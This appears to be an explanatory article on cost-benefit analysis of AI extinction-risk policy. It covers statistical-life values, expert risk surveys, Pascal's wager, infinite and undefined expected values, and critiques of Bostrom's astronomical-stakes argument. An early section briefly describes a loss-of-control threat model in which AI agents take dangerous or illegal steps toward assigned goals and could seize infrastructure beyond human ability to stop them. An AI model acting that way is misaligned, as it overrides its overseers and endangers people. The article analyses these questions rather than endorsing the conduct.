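# Infinite and extreme expected-value arguments in cost-benefit analysis of AI risk policy

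## Cost-benefit analysis and the risk of an AI catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether a policy is worth adopting. An analyst estimates the policy's benefits and costs, converts both into a common unit, usually money, and compares the totals. US regulators use it for car safety and air pollution, among other things. Economists, researchers and campaigners now apply it, or similar reasoning, to artificial intelligence (AI), where the possible harm includes human extinction. Some of them work with ordinary finite numbers. Others make extreme-stakes arguments, which multiply a probability of human extinction by a loss that is infinite, astronomically large or without a fixed bound, and whose conclusions depend on the size of that loss. Judging these arguments requires understanding the ordinary method first, beginning with how governments price a risk of death.

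### Pricing a small risk of death

Economists infer a money value for lives from how people deal with small risks. Willingness to pay is the most that people would give up for a given reduction in risk. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the standard illustration in a post on AI safety spending. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, and US federal agencies use a similar or sometimes higher figure. It is a rate of exchange between money and risk, not the amount someone would accept to die or the price of a particular person's life.

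Airbags are a convenient test case for cost-benefit analysis. They add several hundred dollars to the price of a new car, or about $6 billion a year across the United States, and prevent roughly 5,000 deaths a year, at a cost of $1.2 million per death prevented. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $50 billion a year, about eight times the cost. Had airbags cost ten times as much, the cost would have exceeded the benefit.

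If $10 million is the right value for a statistical life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per head. For some 340 million Americans, the total is about $34 trillion. The growth economist Chad Jones uses reasoning of this kind in his model of how much to spend on AI safety. Jones is on leave from Stanford at the AI company Anthropic, but he published the model before the move.

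The $100,000 figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because it applies a rate revealed by people's choices about risks of 1 in 100,000 to a risk a thousand times larger. A household can pay $100 with little sacrifice, but as the payment grows toward $100,000, each further dollar is harder to give up. People also cannot pay more than they own or can borrow, so simple multiplication overstates willingness to pay as the risk grows. For certain death, it implies a payment of $10 million from people who have a small fraction of that.

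### Later losses and uncertain ones

A policy's benefits arrive over time, so analysts discount them, giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3% a year, $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today; at 1% it is worth about $370,000. One reason for discounting is that economic growth will probably make people in the future richer, so an extra dollar will mean less to them. Another is pure time preference, which gives well-being itself less weight merely because it comes later. Many philosophers and some economists reject pure time preference.

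How much the discount rate matters for AI depends on which losses the analyst counts. At 3%, a catastrophe ten years away loses only about a quarter of its weight. The rate matters much more if the analyst counts the loss of every later generation. A yearly loss of *B* that continues forever has a present value of *B*/*r* at discount rate *r*, which is 33 times the yearly loss at 3% and 1,000 times at 0.1%. At a rate of zero the sum has no limit, so an analyst can move from a large finite stake to an unbounded one by lowering the discount rate, without changing any belief about AI.

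Cost-benefit analysis can account for uncertainty by using expected value, which is the sum of the values of a policy's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected utility is the same sum with utilities in place of values. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to people, and it may rise more slowly than money. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, equal percentage gains count equally, so a rise from $50,000 to $55,000 matters as much as one from $5 million to $5.5 million.

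The newsletter Platypus Economics considers a gamble in which powerful AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. After 40 years, the survivors are about 45 times as rich as people today, but there is about a one in three chance that nobody has survived. The gamble looks very attractive in terms of expected income, which is about 30 times today's (two-thirds of 45). Platypus Economics concludes that logarithmic utility also favours the gamble, but that depends on how good life already is. If death has a utility of 0 and life at today's income has a utility of *u*, growth raises the survivors' utility to *u* + 3.8, because the logarithm of 45 is about 3.8. The gamble is then better than a world of constant incomes if 0.67 × (*u* + 3.8) is greater than *u*, which holds for any *u* below about 7.7.

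Suppose instead that the probabilities and incomes are the same, but additional wealth stops improving life beyond some point. The gamble is then worth taking only if the best attainable life is at least 1.5 times as good as life now. Logarithmic utility, by contrast, has no upper limit, so the benefits of enough growth can outweigh a substantial risk of extinction.

### What the catastrophe is supposed to be

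An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual account of how AI might cause one starts with people delegating tasks to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that companies and governments increasingly hand tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and that an agent may take dangerous or illegal steps toward a goal that a person set. The fear is that far more capable systems would do the same with the power to hack anything, design weapons or seize critical infrastructure, and that people could no longer stop them.

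Loss of control is one of four causes of an AI catastrophe listed by Kauk (2026) in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which takes the list from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues. The others are people who use AI deliberately for mass harm, competition that pushes firms or armies to deploy unsafe systems, and accidents, leaks or thefts at the organisations that develop AI.

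*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that writers also use "doom" to mean different things, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe in general. The difference matters for cost-benefit analysis because the value of a statistical life puts a price only on deaths, and people who have permanently lost control of their future may still be alive. Anyone who multiplies a probability of "extinction or disempowerment" by $10 million per person is assuming that disempowerment is as bad as death.

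### How likely researchers think it is

The newest large survey is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. In the general question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

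These figures are higher than in the 2023 survey, when the median was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology. Answers also varied widely. Kauk reports that in 2023 the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. A few very high answers pull the mean above the median, to nearly twice the median in the newest survey and more than three times in the previous one, so an analyst who uses "the expert estimate" has to choose between the two.

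The 10% figure is tentative. AI Impacts wrote to researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues, and about one in ten replied. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

An older complaint is about the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take part in the 2023 round, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take an existential-risk perspective from the start. AI Impacts points out that every respondent who finished the survey answered questions about such outcomes in two different ways, and that four wordings produced similar medians. That is a fair answer to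 the worry that one phrase produced the result, but a weaker answer to Dietterich, because researchers who refuse to take the survey are missing from the results however the questions are worded.

Smaller polls show a similar spread of estimates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% probability to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and another group thought too little is known to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

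Some individuals give higher or lower estimates. The Los Angeles Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compiles estimates from secondary sources, ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta.

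Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This does not confirm the 10% figure, because the models had probably learned from text that included the published surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments.

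Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that warns against building superintelligent AI, cited the survey in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as showing "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question covered disempowerment as well as death, and it is impossible to tell from the answer how the respondents divided their 10% between the two. People also dispute whether such probabilities mean anything at all.

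To compare policies, an analyst needs to know the marginal risk reduction, the amount by which each policy lowers the probability of catastrophe. Even a perfect estimate of the total risk doesn't provide this. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may believe that a given law would remove half of it or none of it. At the US rate, a law that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% is worth about $10,000 a person, while one that lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100.

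### Four claims about the size of the loss

People who argue from the possible end of humanity may be making any of four claims about the stakes, and they often switch between them. The differences become clear when someone multiplies the stakes by the probability of catastrophe to calculate an expected value.

If the loss from extinction is treated as infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction carries the same expected loss as an even chance. A policy that removes half of the risk and a policy that removes a millionth of it both leave an infinite expected loss. Adding the finite cost of either policy does not change that total, so a simple expected-value calculation gives no reason to prefer the more effective one.

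An expected value can be infinite or undefined even when every possible outcome is finite. Suppose the loss is 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If comparable gains are also possible, the expected value may be undefined, because the sum depends on the order of its terms. But if the worst possible outcome is a finite loss, however terrible, the expected loss is finite too.

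The loss from human extinction can be treated as finite but astronomically large, consisting mostly of people who would never be born. Suppose extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives. Lowering its probability by one in a billion then saves ten million lives in expectation. Because the loss is finite, an analyst can still rank policies, with twice the reduction in risk worth twice as much. But almost any cost to people now alive looks small by comparison, and the result depends on a probability too small for anyone to check. It also depends on the discount rate, since a rate of 3% a year gives almost no weight to lives a few centuries away.

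In this case, the loss is the deaths of people now alive, and its probability is not tiny. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a policy that lowers the chance by one percentage point prevents 80 million of them. The $100,000 per person in the worked example is this kind of figure. These numbers are far larger than those in an analysis of airbags, but they are finite and exclude future generations, and a policy can still fail the test if it costs too much or achieves too little.

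How AI policies compare in a cost-benefit analysis depends partly on the size of the loss assigned to a catastrophe. An audit duty for AI developers is a limited, revisable step that may reduce risk slightly at a modest cost. A worldwide halt to development might reduce it more, but at a very large cost, including forgone cures and economic growth. If the analysis counts the deaths of people now alive, either policy could come out ahead, depending on estimates that people can dispute and revise. If the loss is infinite, the costs of the policies drop out of the comparison, and if it is astronomical, they nearly do. Sceptics complain, as TVW notes, that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from more immediate harms and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. If that talk rests on an infinite or astronomical loss, the fault may lie in the form of the argument. If it rests on a 10%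 chance that people now living will die, the sceptics have to dispute the 10% or show that the proposed policy would do little to reduce it.

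## Infinite and undefined expected values

### Pascal's wager

The best-known argument from an infinite stake comes from the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal, in notes published after his death as the *Pensées*. Pascal wrote that reason cannot establish whether God exists, but everyone has to live either as a believer or not, so the choice is a bet. A believer gives up some worldly pleasures and may gain an eternity of happiness. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) sets out the bet as a decision table with a row for each option and a column for each way the world might be. The entries *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are any finite utilities.

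| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₂ |
| Wager against God | *f*₁ | *f*₃ |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected utility of *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₂. Any positive fraction of infinity is infinite, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite. Wagering against God has an expected utility of *p* × *f*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃, which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected utility whether *p* is one half or one in a billion, and whatever finite amount the believer has to give up.

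Pascal's argument depends on a contrast between an option with some chance of an infinite payoff and an option with none. If human extinction is an infinite loss, the equivalent in AI policy would be a law that made the probability of extinction exactly zero, which would have a finite expected loss and beat every alternative. No real law could do this, since even a worldwide ban on advanced AI might fail or someone might break it. The argument therefore doesn't support adopting a law at any price just because it might prevent extinction. Every available policy leaves an infinite expected loss, so a 1% chance of extinction counts as no better than a 90% chance. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, lists this among the standard problems with ranking options by their expectations.

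Hájek argues that the same flaw makes Pascal's own argument invalid. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinite, so this strategy has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Hájek calls these mixed strategies because they mix the two original options. Someone who ignores the question and goes out for a beer may still end up believing in God one day. If that has any positive probability, going out for a beer also has infinite expected utility, and every action is as good as every other.

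*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* replies that after an unlucky roll of the die, an atheist faces Pascal's choice again, and that someone who keeps rolling will almost certainly end up believing. A legislature can likewise vote again on a law it has rejected. However, a catastrophe might happen before the next vote, and the reply offers no way to compare two policies that both leave some risk.

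### A licensing law and an audit duty

Two AI policies with invented figures show how much the ranking depends on the size of the loss. A licensing law, which requires developers to get government permission before they train the largest systems, costs $400 billion and lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. An audit duty, which requires developers to let outside inspectors examine their safety measures, costs $5 billion and lowers the chance from 10% to 9.998%. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, extinction would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, so the licensing law is worth $340 billion and the audit duty $68 billion before costs.

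| | Chance of extinction | Cost | Net benefit if the loss is $3,400 trillion | Expected loss if the loss is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | $0 | $0 | ∞ |
| Audit duty | 9.998% | $5 billion | $63 billion | ∞ |
| Licensing law | 9.99% | $400 billion | −$60 billion | ∞ |

With the finite loss, the audit duty is worth adopting and the licensing law is not. If an analyst doubles the value of a statistical life, the licensing law comes out ahead, with a net benefit of $280 billion against $131 billion for the audit duty. With the infinite loss, all three options rank equally, and so do choosing among them at random and repealing every existing safety law.

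An option with some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss has an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined because taking infinitely many things away from infinitely many can leave any number. For example, removing the even numbers from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above five leaves five. Advanced AI might help civilisation to last forever, and a licensing law might cause an infinite loss by preventing that. Pascal's critics raise a similar possibility, such as the god described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

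Tarsney attributes the consequence for decisions to the philosopher Nick Bostrom ("Infinite Ethics", 2011). An option with any chance of both an infinitely good outcome and an infinitely bad one is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to any other option. Anyone open-minded enough to give both outcomes some probability under every policy therefore cannot compare any policies.

*On infinite ethics* nevertheless tentatively concludes that people should try to ensure that civilisation reaches a wise and technologically mature future, with a better understanding of such questions. That is a sensible reason to avoid extinction, but it doesn't come from calculating expected values, which remain undefined. To choose between policies, people would still have to compare how likely each is to lead to that future.

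### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair is to rank options by their probability of the infinite outcome. Hájek discusses a version by the philosopher George Schlesinger, who proposes that when expected utilities tie, people should choose the option most likely to win the prize. This rules out the coin toss, and in the AI example it favours the licensing law, because 9.99% is lower than 9.998%. But Pascal never stated this principle, and it is not part of the rule of maximising expected utility.

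Other repairs change how people measure value, so that the expectations are no longer equal. *Taking stock of infinite value* (Bartha, 2007) uses relative utilities, which are ratios between the utilities of outcomes, and allows those ratios to be infinite. Salvation can then be infinitely better than any worldly good, while a 50% chance of salvation is worth half as much as certain salvation.

Hájek gets a similar result from the surreal numbers, a system devised by John Conway in which infinite numbers obey ordinary arithmetic. The infinite number ω is larger than every whole number, but ω/6 is smaller than ω/2, which is smaller than ω. If extinction costs ω dollars, the expected total cost is 0.09998ω plus $5 billion under the audit duty and 0.0999ω plus $400 billion under the licensing law. The total is lower under the licensing law because it reduces the expected cost of extinction by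 a further 0.00008ω, which is infinite, and adds only $395 billion in other costs.

A lexical rule gives the same result without infinite numbers. The analyst scores each option once for its chance of the supreme outcome and once for its ordinary, finite goods, and compares the second scores only if the first are exactly equal. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

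These repairs restore a ranking, but even a tiny difference in the probability of catastrophe now overrides every finite good. The licensing law would still rank above the audit duty if it cost $400 trillion, or if it lowered the risk by only one part in a trillion more. Almost any decision might slightly change the chance of extinction, including decisions about school meals or road repairs, so policies would rarely tie exactly and ordinary costs would rarely affect the ranking. The ranking would depend entirely on guesses about minute differences in risk, and an analyst who misjudged which of two policies was slightly safer would recommend the wrong one regardless of cost.

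People don't treat their own lives this way. They accept small risks of death in exchange for ordinary benefits, which is why economists can calculate the value of a statistical life. Expected utility theory normally assumes that people can make such trades. Its continuity axiom requires that, for any best, middling and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. A lexical rule breaks this axiom because it ranks every gamble with a real chance of the supreme outcome above any ordinary benefit.

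Using surreal numbers creates a further difficulty when infinite gains are also possible. If the loss from extinction and the gain from an everlasting civilisation are both ω, the analyst can subtract one probability from the other. But if the gain is instead ω², which is infinitely larger than ω, any real-valued increase in its probability outweighs even certain extinction. The analyst has to choose the sizes of the infinities, and no observation could show that the choice was wrong.

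Infinite value might instead consist of a finite amount of well-being each year, forever. Hájek considers ranking such futures by their long-run average, which puts an eternity of good cognac above an eternity of mediocre coffee even though both have infinite total utility. But a finite period has no effect on an average over infinite time, so the costs of a licensing law would not affect the comparison even if people bore them for a million years.

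Stochastic dominance, the principle that Tarsney defends, is more cautious. One option dominates another if, for every possible payoff, it is at least as likely to yield that payoff or a better one, and for some payoff it is more likely to do so. Of two laws that cost the same, the one that leaves a lower risk of extinction is better, even if extinction is an infinite loss. In the worked example, however, the licensing law is safer and the audit duty is cheaper, so neither dominates. Tarsney argues that the principle can settle many more choices when people account for their uncertainty about everything else of value in the world, but his main results concern finite payoffs.

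Hájek's remaining repair replaces the infinite payoff with a finite one, large enough that even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability would still have reason to wager. Expected values can then distinguish wagering outright from letting a coin toss decide whether to wager, and costs count again in principle. But the payoff has to be so large that tiny probabilities can decide the result, as in Pascal's mugging.

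### When every outcome is finite

An expected value can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite, as in the earlier example of endlessly doubling losses. The St Petersburg game has the same structure, with prizes in place of losses. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, with the prize doubling for each further toss. Someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite price to play, although half of all games pay only $2. The expected value is infinite only because it includes prizes that nobody could pay. If the bank can pay at most 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected prize is $41.

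Introducing losses can make the expected value undefined. The Pasadena game, which Wilkinson (2026) discusses in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, uses the same coin tosses, but the payoffs alternate between gains and losses: 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which approaches about 0.69 in that order. Repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses makes the sum approach about 0.35 instead. Reordering the terms can produce any total, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

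The Cauchy distribution has the same defect, but its payoffs vary continuously. It gives each value *v* a probability density of 1/(π(1 + *v*²)), a symmetric hump around zero. Extreme values become rarer so slowly that the gains alone contribute an infinite amount to the expectation, and so do the losses. Their total depends on the range over which one adds up the probability-weighted values as *A* grows. Adding from −*A* to *A* gives zero, but adding from −*A* to 2*A* gives about 0.22. Repeating the gamble doesn't produce a stable average either, because the average of a million draws is as widely scattered as a single draw.

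Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future may also be undefined. The argument isn't specific to AI, and it rests on three assumptions: a life matters equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. Many people who give great weight to future generations accept all three.

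Wilkinson then models life in the distant future as separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. The expansion of the universe eventually separates them so far that a disaster in one cannot affect the others. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and some chance of founding another, and value is proportional to the total number of years the clusters last. A year in a cluster may be good or bad on average, because the future could contain great misery.

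If a cluster has a 1% chance a year of dying out and a 0.9% chance of founding another, it and its descendants last an average of 1,000 cluster-years in total. If the chance of founding another rises to 0.99%, the average is 10,000. As the gap between the two chances closes, the average grows without limit. When they are equal, all the clusters eventually die out, so the total is finite, but its average is infinite. Since those years may be good or bad, the expected value has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, so it is undefined, as in the Cauchy distribution.

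If clusters multiply faster than they die out, they may last forever, which brings back the infinite outcomes that Wilkinson sets aside. In the purely finite version, the expectation is undefined if the two rates are exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. It is also undefined for an analyst who is unsure of the rates and spreads belief evenly over small gaps between them, down to zero.

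One objection to the model is that a single event, such as some exotic physical process, might destroy every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that such events may be impossible, and that the model needs only some positive probability, because mixing an undefined expectation with a well-behaved one leaves the whole undefined. The argument therefore depends on refusing to assign the model zero probability. Wilkinson doesn't insist on this refusal for the Pasadena game, since being open-minded about every possible outcome doesn't require being open-minded about every possible probability distribution. The cluster model is much more plausible than the Pasadena game, but a critic could still use the same distinction against it.

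If Wilkinson is right, expected value alone cannot show that lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% is better, because both options carry some chance of the same troublesome future. It cannot even show that two breakfast cereals are equally good choices when they have identical effects on the future.

An analyst can avoid this problem by giving up one of the assumptions. Discounting future well-being at 1% a year makes the expectation finite when clusters die out and reproduce at equal rates, but many philosophers reject such pure time preference. Another option is to let utility rise more slowly than value for very good outcomes and fall more slowly for very bad ones. Wilkinson accepts that this works if utility flattens quickly enough, but looks for a solution that keeps risk neutrality, the view that a gain twice as large is always worth twice as much.

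That solution, invariant value theory, orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and cuts off the same small share of probability at each end. It takes the expected value of what remains, then lets the share shrink towards zero. In a symmetric distribution, the gains and losses cancel at every step, which gives the intuitive answer of zero. An extended version applies the same method to the difference between two options. It favours lowering the risk of extinction if the future is more likely to be good than bad. The extended version violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged.

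It also implies that if the future follows this kind of distribution and is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability that humanity survives is worth more than any finite benefit to people now alive. Wilkinson calls this result surprising and suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will share it, though the true distribution may be too irregular for any of them to evaluate. The licensing law would again be preferred to the audit duty at any finite cost, even though every possible outcome is finite.

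## Very small probabilities of astronomically large losses

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) is the standard example of an argument from a finite but astronomically large loss. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would then save a hundred million (10^8) lives in expectation.

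Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run as software. Including those, he estimates that civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Bostrom writes that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion lives.

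The arithmetic in that sentence is wrong. A 1% chance of 10^52 lives is 10^50 expected lives, and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. The product is 10^30 lives. Bostrom's figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10^20, so he understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found the same error in a thread titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Correcting it doesn't weaken the argument, since 10^20 lives already outweigh anything a government could spend, but it is a bad sign that an error this large makes no difference to the recommendation.

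The argument has four premises. The future could contain an enormous number of lives. Their value adds up, so twice as many good lives are twice as good. Surviving this century gives humanity a lasting chance of reaching that future, not just a short reprieve. Finally, the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

Some philosophers reject the claim about adding up value because they think we have moral reasons to make existing people happy but none to create happy people. On that view, the loss from extinction falls mainly on the 8 billion people now alive. The objections to the other premises apply even if every future life counts in full.

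### If every century is dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, accepts both the adding up of value and the rule of maximising expected value, and asks how much surviving this century would achieve. The paper starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, another philosopher. Each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same probability *r* of ending in extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

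*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, that equals four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it equals nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival secures the value of this century, *v*, plus the expected value of all the later ones, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and those add up to *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth

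*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of a given proportional cut in risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When risk is high, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect less time before a later catastrophe, and the two effects cancel out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only the value of one century.

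This result is very far from Bostrom's. If a century of human life is 10 billion lives and the risk is 20%, *v*/*r* is 50 billion lives. Bostrom subtracts 10^-20 from the risk, so the cut is worth 10^-20 × *v*/*r*, or half a billionth of one life.

Part of the difference comes from the assumption that every century has the same value, whereas Bostrom expects a much larger population in space. If the value of a century instead grows with the square of the time elapsed, and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like the present one. If value grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread out in all directions at a steady speed, the same cut is worth about 60 centuries. At a risk of 0.2% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 centuries if value grows with the square and 75 million if it grows with the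 cube. Growth can therefore make the value of reducing risk astronomical again, but mainly for people who think the risk is low.

If value grows exponentially, however, the expected value of the future can be infinite. Growth of 25% a century, or about 0.2% a year, is enough to offset a 20% risk per century. Thorstad thinks endless exponential growth is implausible. Income per head growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries, and well-being need not rise in proportion to income.

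A policy might also reduce risk in later centuries, for example by founding an institution that lasts. But if the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

### Three mistakes in counting future lives

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. One mistake is to use cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at some point over a long period, when people today can affect only the risk in nearby centuries. Bostrom's billion years are ten million centuries. If the risk per century is *r*, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which reaches 10^-8 only if *r* is at most about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Estimates of this century's risk are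 often 15–20%, so cutting cumulative risk by even 10^-8 requires the risk per century to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay there.

That calculation assumes the risk is the same in every century. If nearly all the danger falls in this century, lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 does raise the chance of a billion-year future by about 10^-8.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the other ways humanity could die out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But people who escape an engineered plague may still die in some other catastrophe. With a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000.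 If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000.

Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so even the highest of these costs might be acceptable in a rich country. However, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, and biosecurity no longer looks better than those charities. The correction is smaller for AI if AI is the main danger. In the simple model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's AI risk is worth *fv* times AI's share of the total risk.

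It is also a mistake to assume that humanity will fill all the available space. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill multiply the number of people the Milky Way could support by the time it could support them to get 10^36 future lives. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century reduces this only to 4 × 10^25, because the calculation treats the galaxy as full from the start.

Demographers instead project how many people are likely to be born. According to Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives, lowering the risk by 10^-8 saves 300 lives, compared with the hundred million in Bostrom's calculation. Fertility could recover over the centuries. Thorstad also leaves digital minds out of this part of the analysis, which is a serious gap in a reply to Bostrom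 because the figure of 10^52 depends on them.

Even if humanity settles space, the value of reducing existential risk depends on how fast settlement spreads. Thorstad adapts a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts settling the stars a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's version, spending $1 million on existential risk does more good than spending it on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends settlers to the next star, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century.

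### If the danger passes

Critics of this reasoning reply that the risk may be high now but fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils", and Ord also believes humanity is living through one. If so, surviving this century could lead to a very long future.

*High risk, low reward* extends the simple model to cover this possibility. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% thereafter. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, and the safe future after that is worth 999 centuries of human life. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.8 and 999 gives a benefit of 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) The table below gives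 the value of the same policy under other assumptions, in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

The policy is very valuable only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterward is very low. A person who faces a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. If the danger lasts all year, that person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to spend the money enjoying the time left.

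Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall and finds none convincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A machine that had taken over the Earth could probably also reach Mars.

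A stronger argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that danger in the model comes from consumption, while people who fear AI or engineered viruses are worried about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it.

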